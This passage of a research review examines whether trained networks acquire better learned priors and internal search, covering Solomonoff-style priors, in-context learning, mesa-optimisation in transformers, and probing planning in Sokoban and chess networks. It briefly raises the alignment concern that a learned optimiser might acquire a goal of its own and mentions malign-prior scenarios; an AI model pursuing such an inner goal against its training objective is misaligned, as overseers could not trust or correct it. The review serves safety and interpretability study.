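Bushnaq offers two conjectures to connect the bound to programs. The first is that a Bayesian learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory would predict almost as well as the network learner, losing only a fixed number of bits for describing the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a program can simulate a network. The second is the converse, that a network learner would predict almost as well as the program learner. This is probably false for arbitrary architectures. For example, Bushnaq's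 definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, and some of these can't run programs.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can run programs if they write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first expected this to be enough for a proof. But the proof also requires that parameters a program doesn't use do no harm, whatever their values, and Bushnaq's attempts kept producing a bound that multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than one. If that factor is real and not just a product of the proof method, it would be evidence for a poor built-in prior, because it resembles the language with repeated characters, where every program was ten times too long.

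A reply to *Proof idea* questions whether program length is relevant. A Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses has a bounded excess loss for any choice of prior weights, and the bound depends on program length only if someone sets the weights by length. For continuous parameters, the excess grows roughly as λ log n, where n is the number of examples and λ, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly the region of good parameter settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. If λ is 1,000, going from a million examples to a billion adds about 10,000 bits to the excess. With enough data, this term outweighs any fixed term for description length, so the geometry of the parameter space may matter more than the length of the shortest program.

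These results also concern a learner that averages over all parameter settings. *Proof idea* calls gradient descent a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of that learner. Mingard and colleagues found agreement between the two in small networks, which supports the comparison, but the parity problem shows that the approximation can fail completely.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the ideal is informative about machine learning. An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computer can run a universal predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build an endless sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. A program containing a copy of the predictor could get every bit right.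 Every real network is computable, so none has a universal prior in Christiano's sense.

Sterkenburg argues that it is uninformative to say networks approximate the ideal, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits. Sterkenburg accepts that the resemblance Mingard and colleagues measured between a network's prior and a common compression algorithm is interesting and possibly important, but sees little use in treating that prior as a stand-in for *the* universal prior. It is more useful to find out which data this particular bias suits and which it doesn't.

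The argument from weak priors doesn't depend on trained networks resembling Solomonoff induction, since a learner with limited computing power can also prefer brevity and match the data poorly. The malign-prior scenarios are harder to apply to these networks, because they assume unlimited running time and a learner that gives every program some weight.

### What falling loss says about priors

A learner with a poor prior needs more examples, so the natural test of premise 1 is to compare how much different networks learn from the same data. The most prominent recent figures instead compare how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, and found that the average log loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

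A lower loss can come from more computing power, more or better data, or a better architecture, and we can't tell which from these figures. They are also insensitive to the quality of the prior. If a bad prior adds ten billion bits to a learner's total loss over ten trillion words of training text, the average increase is a thousandth of a bit per word. A network with a poor prior and plenty of data can thus end up with nearly the same loss as one with a good prior and less data, unless the first network's bias prevents it from representing the right predictor.

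gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a plain explanation of the acceleration, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the bend in the line reflects timing more than any sudden change in how networks learn. Kaplan adds that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't reveal a prior or a search routine that a model acquires at that stage.

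In a smaller experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) separated the effects of data and models. They combined public model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, the newer data multiplied the compute efficiency of training by 12, and the newer recipes multiplied it by 3.7.

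A recipe includes the architecture, the initial parameters and the training method, which together make up the built-in prior. A factor of 3.7 over six years is about 24% a year, and some of it may come from faster training that doesn't change the prior. Built-in priors therefore seem to have improved only slowly at this scale. The larger gain from data is harder to interpret, because a prior is weak only relative to some data, and filtering a text collection can improve the match between prior and data without any change to the network. Neither factor measures how far today's priors are from the best possible ones, and that distance determines how many bits a learned prior could save.

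### Evolution as a precedent

Hubinger and colleagues treat human evolution as, to some extent, an existence proof for learned optimisers. Like gradient descent, natural selection works by local changes. Each change has to survive, and the process still produced brains that plan. So search can be reached by a path of mostly useful steps, although most lineages, including plants, never evolved it.

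Evolution favoured brains that learn for a reason that may not apply to gradient descent. It selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome holds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. This is too little to encode what a person will need to know, so the genome has to encode a compact way of learning and planning. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so the parameters can store what is learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore see no such funnel in ordinary deep learning, though one might appear if an outer process designed architectures for many problems at once.

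Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that this difference undermines the analogy. Evolution selected a learning process and a system of rewards, and people acquired their values by learning during their lives. Training a network is more like this learning than like evolution. On this view, the gap between reproductive success and what people care about doesn't show that gradient descent will produce a similar gap between the training objective and a network's goal.

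The objection is strongest against the claim that a learned optimiser will have a goal of its own. It is weaker against the claim that an outer process can produce an inner learner with a better prior, since Pope's own description of evolution includes such a learner. But we can't use the human case to estimate how likely this is in a network, because the bottleneck that pushed evolution towards a learner is missing or much wider there. The comparison is closer if a trained network learns from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed, as a brain learns while its genes stay fixed.

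## Do trained networks learn better priors than the ones they start with?

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the model needs fewer examples than gradient descent would need to train a network on the same task from random parameters, it must be using expectations acquired in training that suit the task better than the built-in prior does. That would show that training has given the model a better prior, whether or not the model searches or has a goal.

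### A fast learner inside a slow one

Researchers were training networks to learn in this way before large language models existed. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, started from a complaint much like Christiano's, that a network of the time needed nearly 40 days of play to master an Atari game that took a person two hours. They blamed this largely on "the lack of a good prior", which meant the network had to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch.

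They solved this by training one network on many problems. Each trial presented a new problem for several episodes, and the score was the total reward across them. The network was recurrent, so it carried an internal state from one step to the next, and it kept this state between the episodes of a trial. It also received its own past actions and rewards as inputs, so it could use the early episodes to work out which problem it was facing. The parameters changed slowly over many trials, while the internal state adapted quickly within each one. Exploration didn't need a separate reward because, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, exploring a new problem quickly raises the reward in later episodes.

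In one set of problems, the trained network chose among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With five machines and ten pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random pulls and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for this kind of problem. Ten pulls are far too few for gradient descent to train a network from random parameters, so the trained network must have started with a useful prior.

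On harder problems, the learned procedure did worse than the Gittins index. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times on average and the Gittins index won 463.7 times. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

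### Why the best predictor acts as a Bayesian

Prediction leads to the same kind of learning. Suppose training draws a task τ with probability p(τ), and the task then produces a sequence x with probability p(x | τ). The network sees the sequences but not the names of the tasks, so its data come from the mixture

$$\mu(x) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,p(x \mid \tau)$$

The expected log loss of a network π is the entropy of μ, which no network can reduce, plus a penalty that is zero only when π gives every sequence the same probability as μ. The network with the lowest loss therefore predicts exactly as the mixture does, and by the rules of probability the mixture's next prediction is

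$$\mu(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x_{1:t})\,p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \tau)$$

This is Bayes' rule with the task distribution as the prior. Predicting well across a mixture of tasks requires working out from the sequence so far which task produced it, so nobody has to program Bayesian inference into the network. The result describes the ideal network, and a real one may be unable to represent the mixture or may fail to learn it in training. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result.

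It also matters whether the prior a network learns covers only its training tasks or the wider distribution they came from. For example, a mint might make coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a network might train on only two of them, with chances of 20% and 60%. A memorising predictor treats the two training coins as equally likely at first and updates those odds after each flip. A generalising predictor starts with a uniform prior over the mint's whole range, so after h heads in n flips it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2).

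| Flips so far | Memorising predictor: chance of heads | Generalising predictor: chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| 6 heads in 10 | 59% | 58% |
| 9 heads in 10 | 60% | 83% |
| 90 heads in 100 | 60% | 89% |

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training coins. But on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its prediction settles at 60%, and its loss stays about a third of a bit per flip above the minimum. Both predictors contain a learned prior, but only the generalising predictor's prior helps with new coins.

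A narrow prior can greatly reduce the amount of data a predictor needs on the tasks it covers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. With 128 training tasks, a predictor whose prior covered only those tasks came close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while one whose prior covered the general kind of task needed about 10,000 symbols to catch up.

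### Gradient steps inside a network

The Bayesian account describes a network's predictions but not how the network computes them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) looked for the mechanism in transformers they had trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers, and the next item was that list multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so memorising matrices didn't help and the network had to estimate each one from the sequence itself.

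Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines earlier parts of its input, can make such an estimate. A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the partner of 3 with a rule of the form y = φx. Start from φ = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, of size η, on the squared error

$$L(\varphi) = \tfrac12 (2 - \varphi)^2 + \tfrac12 (4 - 2\varphi)^2$$

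The gradient at zero is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so the step gives φ = 10η and a prediction of 30η. A simplified attention layer gets the same result by multiplying each earlier target by the product of its input and the new input, adding these up, and scaling the sum by η: η(2×3 + 4×6) = 30η. If η is 0.2, the prediction is 6, which is correct. The right step size depends on the inputs in the context, and further layers can correct for this.

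These simplified single-layer networks learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. The match was closest when the researchers allowed for a learned step size and a learned starting estimate. These two quantities are a learned prior because they determine what the network predicts before it has seen much data. In a six-layer network, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention unit with almost no loss of accuracy.

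The predictions of complete transformers with seven attention layers improved along the sequence in nearly the same way as those of a more refined algorithm run for seven steps. The researchers had tuned this algorithm for performance, not to match the network. The trained networks could also solve regression problems from examples in their input, although they had trained only on sequences.

The 2023 paper calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser, following Hubinger and colleagues, and describes the set-up as a toy model. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the starting points of its training sequences meet a certain condition. The procedure recovers the true distribution only under a stricter condition, so training can produce a poor learning procedure.

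### Do language models learn this way?

The claim about gradient steps goes back to *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), which studied transformers trained directly on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that language models train on ordinary text, which rarely consists of lists of solved problems. The theoretical constructions also require some parameter matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the matrices in real language models are far denser.

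Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They put up to eight examples of a text classification task in its input, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples with gradient descent. The model's most likely next words often differed between the two methods. Reordering the examples in the input changed the model's predictions, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence do depend on the order, but much less than the model's predictions did when the examples were in its input.

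These results count against the strong claim that in-context learning in language models is the same algorithm as gradient descent. The models could still have a better learned prior, and some of the evidence suggests that they do. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on sorting news stories by topic, and fine-tuning on 512 raised it to 69%. Shen and colleagues report that in-context learning achieved comparable results with far fewer examples. They suggest that the model identifies the task from the examples and then applies what it has already learned about that task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent, because 200 passes over eight examples make overfitting likely. Fine-tuning also started from the pretrained parameters.

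*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) measured a language model's prior more directly. GPT-3 received several regression problems in a row in a single input. Its prior for the intercept, the value of the line at zero, was initially centred on zero, but it had shifted towards −100 after three problems with a true intercept of −100. The model was therefore updating its prior for this kind of task, as well as its answer to each problem.

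Developers can also build a learning procedure into the network. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed a layer that finds the best linear fit to everything in the input so far, using up to 30 steps of a standard equation solver for each token (a word or word fragment). They trained versions with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text. The largest had a perplexity of 10.83 on unseen text, against 10.89 for the best existing recurrent design in the comparison. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, so the improvement is about 0.008 bits per token.

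The MesaNet roughly matched a transformer on average perplexity across six text collections. It predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later. On questions that required recalling facts from the input, it was correct 42% of the time, compared with 52% for the transformer. Its gain over other recurrent designs was small, possibly because those designs already learn something about as good as the MesaNet's built-in solver, or because linear fits don't suit text very well. Even with the solver built in, the network still has to learn the quantities that each layer tries to fit.

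### How many tasks does it take?

The coin example had only two training tasks. With more tasks, memorising and generalising predictors become more alike, and a trained network may switch from one to the other. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured the number of tasks at which this switch happens. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights w. The network saw a sequence of up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers x and their weighted sum y plus noise, and had to predict each y. The training set contained M different tasks, and the researchers varied M while keeping the total at 128 million sequences.

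If the M training tasks are all there is, the best estimate of the weights is an average over them:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. A stored task whose squared error is larger by 1 therefore gets about a seventh of the weight. For tasks drawn afresh from the full range, the best estimate is instead ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero:

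$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising estimator did. Above a threshold somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. With about 33,000 tasks (2¹⁵), it trained on each one about 3,900 times on average and still solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

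The threshold rose only modestly for harder problems, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight weights to 2¹⁶ with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. The network also beat a version of the memorising estimator that spread each stored task over a range of similar ones, so it was doing more than storing the tasks imprecisely.

Raventós and colleagues call this in-context learning "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the best Bayesian predictor for its training data. The learned prior therefore depends on more than the data. The training set contained a finite list of tasks, but the network behaved as though the tasks came from a smooth range that included many it wasn't trained on. Something in its built-in prior must have favoured that extrapolation, so in this respect the built-in prior was a good one.

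### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between memorising and generalising by the same kind of accounting as in the interpreter example, where a program's length counts against the bits it saves. They trained transformers on regression, on classification and on a version of the coin example with several outcomes, in which the network saw balls drawn from D different urns. In each case the trained network's predictions were close to a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising were approximately

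$$\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is than the other predictor's on the training tasks. The two K terms are the predictors' description lengths, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and stored data. The memorising predictor stores every urn, so its K grows with D. The researchers fitted the remaining three numbers (γ, a and β), which describe how training behaves, to the networks' predictions.

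Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later, the loss term can overtake it, and the network switches to memorising. More tasks delay the switch because they make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss. Suppose a is 1/2, and doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity gap and halves the loss gap. The switch then takes sixteen times as many steps.

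With only three fitted numbers for each setting, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs in regression, on average, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs in the urn experiments. This is unusually direct evidence that gradient descent can trade off description length against fit, which must be true for Christiano's argument to extend results about ideal learners to networks. However, the evidence covers only a choice between two simple predictors, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they assume compressed file size reflects complexity inside a transformer.

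They also found that networks trained on very diverse tasks still moved slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found movement only towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had checked their result by training smaller networks four times as long, and the threshold did not change. The practical difference may be small, because under the formula the time before a switch can grow without limit as the two predictors become more alike.

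Researchers had already seen the switch back to memorising in image experiments. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input contained eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as a ninth that the network had to label. The network could copy the label from the context or remember which label belonged to which character. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it on characters with newly assigned labels, which it could only get from the context.

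The ability to use the context appeared, peaked and faded over as many as 50 million training steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study used the same settings but stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not record the decline. Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. Having more classes slowed the decline, and a penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent it.

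A learned prior can therefore be a passing stage in training. Adding more kinds of task to the training data favours a general procedure for learning, in line with the 2019 toy model's prediction about varied environments, whereas repeating each task more often favours storing the answers.

Theoretical work derives both effects from simplified models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls steadily with 100. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) considers documents on D topics with a vocabulary of K words. Memorising the topics requires D × K parameters, while the general in-context rule requires K² regardless of the number of topics.

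With 1,000 words and 100 topics, memorising takes 100,000 parameters and the general rule takes a million, so a network should memorise first. With 10,000 topics, memorising takes ten million, so the network should learn the general rule first and later switch to memorising. The exact threshold also depends on how much a context reveals about the next word. It is hard to say where language models fall on this scale because, as Raventós and colleagues note, nobody has a clear way to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

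### Training on random programs

If the training tasks determine the learned prior, a broad enough set of tasks might produce something close to a universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this by training networks on the outputs of random computer programs. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. They compared five architectures, including transformers and several recurrent networks, each in three sizes.

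They first checked the method on simpler data, sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, because the best Bayesian predictor for such data can be computed. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM (a type of recurrent network) matched that predictor, and plain recurrent networks did worse. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers lost this accuracy, while the LSTMs did much better. A learned prior may therefore fail in conditions that training didn't cover.

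Nobody can compute the ideal prediction for data produced by random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with a loose upper limit on its loss, based on the lengths of those programs. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained on random programs also did better than chance on 15 separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which is some evidence of a general learned prior, though the gain was small.

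Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that developers can make useful programs more common in the training data without losing universality, as long as every program has some chance of appearing. In their experiments, a better sampling method made interesting programs 137 times as common. Developers can therefore shape the learned prior through their choice of data, without changing the network's built-in prior.

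### Changing the built-in prior

Christiano's argument is about the quality of the built-in prior, but most of these experiments vary the data. Some change the prior indirectly. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, lowered the number of tasks a network needed in order to generalise, but also somewhat reduced its accuracy. Making a small network wider or deeper raised the number of tasks needed. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly found that wider networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. These results fit the idea that a stronger preference for simplicity favours compact learned procedures, but they don't show what happens when the built-in prior matches the data badly.

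Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering this question in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They trained 430 networks of four kinds: plain networks, convolutional networks (built for images), LSTMs and transformers. One task was to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from a few pictures of shapes. Some networks started from random parameters and trained for 200 steps on each rule. Others started from parameters that an outer training loop had tuned on many other rules, and trained for one step on each new rule.

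| Network | 5 examples, random start | 5 examples, tuned start | 10 examples, random start | 10 examples, tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64% | 82% | 78% | 94% |
| Convolutional | 72% | 84% | 84% | 94% |
| LSTM | 72% | 85% | 82% | 95% |
| Transformer | 72% | 86% | 81% | 94% |

Plain networks, which have no built-in assumptions about the layout of an image, did worst from a random start and gained most from tuning. Tuning also nearly removed the differences between architectures. Both results are what one would expect if a weaker built-in prior leaves more for a learned prior to improve. Bencomo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a network with tuned starting parameters learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture had otherwise needed about 20,000.

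The outer loop was designed to find good starting parameters, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would find a better prior. The learned priors were also narrow. In a modular arithmetic task, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value (the modulus) as hours do at 12, LSTMs that learned from 20 examples had an average squared error of 0.12 for moduli used in tuning and 0.87 for others.

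*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two learners with different built-in biases on the same pools of tasks. The kernel learner uses fixed features of its input, while the feature learner can develop its own. When the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192, both improved on unseen tasks, but the kernel learner became less accurate on the tasks it had trained on. The built-in bias therefore affects how much accuracy on its training tasks a network loses as it learns a broader prior. Because the two learners are different in kind, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a worse prior.

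A weak built-in prior may also make a good learned prior harder to find, so the networks with the most to gain from a better prior may be the least likely to learn one. Bencomo and colleagues report that architectures that did well from a random start tended to benefit more reliably from tuning. In the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, plain recurrent networks fell short of the best predictor on data where large transformers and LSTMs matched it. None of these studies measured whether in-context learning appears sooner, later or not at all as a network's built-in prior is made steadily worse and the network is trained by ordinary prediction on a fixed set of tasks.

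## Do trained networks learn to search?

The networks that learned ridge regression had acquired a better prior, but they could have applied it with a fixed formula. To show that a network searches under the 2019 definition, researchers need evidence that it compares candidates against an objective it represents. Evidence that it has a plan is not enough. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a driver following a memorised route has such a plan without searching.

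### How to look for a plan

Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple model trained to read one fact from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. If h is the list of activations for one square of a board and p is the probe's list of weights, a high value of p · h might mean that a box will move right from that square. The probe could be computing the fact itself rather than reading it from the activations, so researchers also train one on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations and compare the results.

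A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore change the activations to see whether behaviour follows. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

With p = (1, 1), h = (1, 1) and α = 10, the score starts at 2, and adding 4 to each activation raises it to 10. If the box then moves right, the representation helps control the move.

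Another test is to hold the input fixed and run the network for longer. A search usually improves with more time because it can examine more candidates, but so does any procedure that approaches its answer in steps, such as using gradient descent to fit the slope of a line. Improvement alone therefore doesn't show that a network compares candidates.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. Neither the network nor the training method contained a search algorithm or a model of the game's rules. DRC has three layers of memory units arranged in a grid that matches the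 board. It runs through the layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

The researchers compared DRC with other designs, some of which had planning machinery built in:

| Network | Built-in structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Grid-shaped memory, repeated computation | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many image-processing layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
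| Plain convolutional network | Fewer image-processing layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulation of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | Memory without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Value iteration network | A planning routine for grids | 12% | 56% |

The value iteration network's planning routine suited simpler grid mazes, and after a million steps the network solved 80% of levels, compared with 30% for DRC. After ten million steps, DRC was slightly ahead, solving 99% to the value iteration network's 97%. A general network can therefore learn much of what a specialised prior supplies at the start.

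These comparisons don't show that a weaker prior leads to more planning, because the signs of planning appeared in DRC, a network whose built-in layout already suited the game. When the researchers gave DRC extra computing time by freezing the game for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM, whose memory was not laid out to match the board, did badly at Sokoban, and a simple version of it gained nothing from extra computing time.

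Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. Their evidence included DRC's benefit from extra time and the fall of only 3.5% in its performance on levels with seven boxes. These results are consistent with search, but they don't directly show that the network generates candidates, compares them or represents an objective.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to examine the internal activations of an agent of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

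To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the first step of the long route. The agent now took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels, depending on which layer the researchers changed. Adding random patterns of similar size produced this result in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

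The agent's plans became more accurate when it had extra time, and its ability to benefit from that time developed alongside its plan representations during training. The evidence that the agent compares plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues call it qualitative, and it consists of examples in which a longer, workable route replaces an obvious but blocked one. Their study establishes that a plan controls the agent's behaviour and shows candidate plans appearing one after another, but it doesn't identify the score the agent would use to choose between them.

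Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar agent on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations sent a box in the intended direction in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level.

They also investigated why the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse at the start of these loops than at comparable moments, and they improved faster during the loops than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops. The agent had apparently learned in training to delay until its plan was ready.

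Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They found no probe that could read the value of each plan. Also, the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine more positions.

### From a plan to a search

A later study traced the network's connections and reached the opposite conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each a map of the board, hold pieces of routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

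1. It activates squares next to the boxes and the targets, marking possible first and last pushes.
2. Its connections extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

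As an invented example of the last step, suppose two routes start with strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, and each update reduces each route's strength by half of the other's. After three updates the strengths are about 0.29 and −0.05, so the small initial lead has decided which route is chosen.

The researchers tested this step on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and one soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represented two candidates at once and had a mechanism that selected between them. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same mechanism.

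Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a route also works as a score, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. Their argument is weakest on the represented objective, because the network has no single number for the value of a whole plan. This may be why the earlier value probe failed. The network chooses square by square, and it tends to choose short routes because they connect to a target sooner.

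However, an ordinary search program can work similarly. Breadth-first search spreads outwards from a starting point and returns the first route that reaches the goal, without scoring each route. By that standard, the Sokoban agent searches, and its objective is to connect boxes to targets. This objective is minimal, but the result is strong evidence for the second claim because nothing in the training data or method demonstrated a search.

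### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on ten million chess games. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that uses search, had scored the positions and moves, giving 15 billion data points. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), it was rated 2299 in a tournament against engines.

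The player used "no explicit search", but that phrase describes the program around the network. Even that program looked one move ahead, by getting the network's estimate for each legal move and playing the best. Programmers therefore supplied the candidate moves and the rule for choosing among them, and training supplied the scores. The player's rating doesn't show whether the network computed each score by rules of thumb or by looking ahead.

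Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a similar network, from the engine Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines the network with a hand-written search, but the researchers studied the network alone, which sees one position and immediately proposes a move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single winning line, in which the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move.

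They altered a position, such as by removing one piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original, a technique called activation patching. Doing this at the destination of the *third* move reduced the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), so this reduction would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares not directly involved averaged only 0.55.

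Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to an untrained network.

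These results show that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. They concern a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines. Leela is also a less independent test than Sokoban, because it was trained to match move preferences produced by a tree search. The network may have learned to compress a search that its training data already contained.

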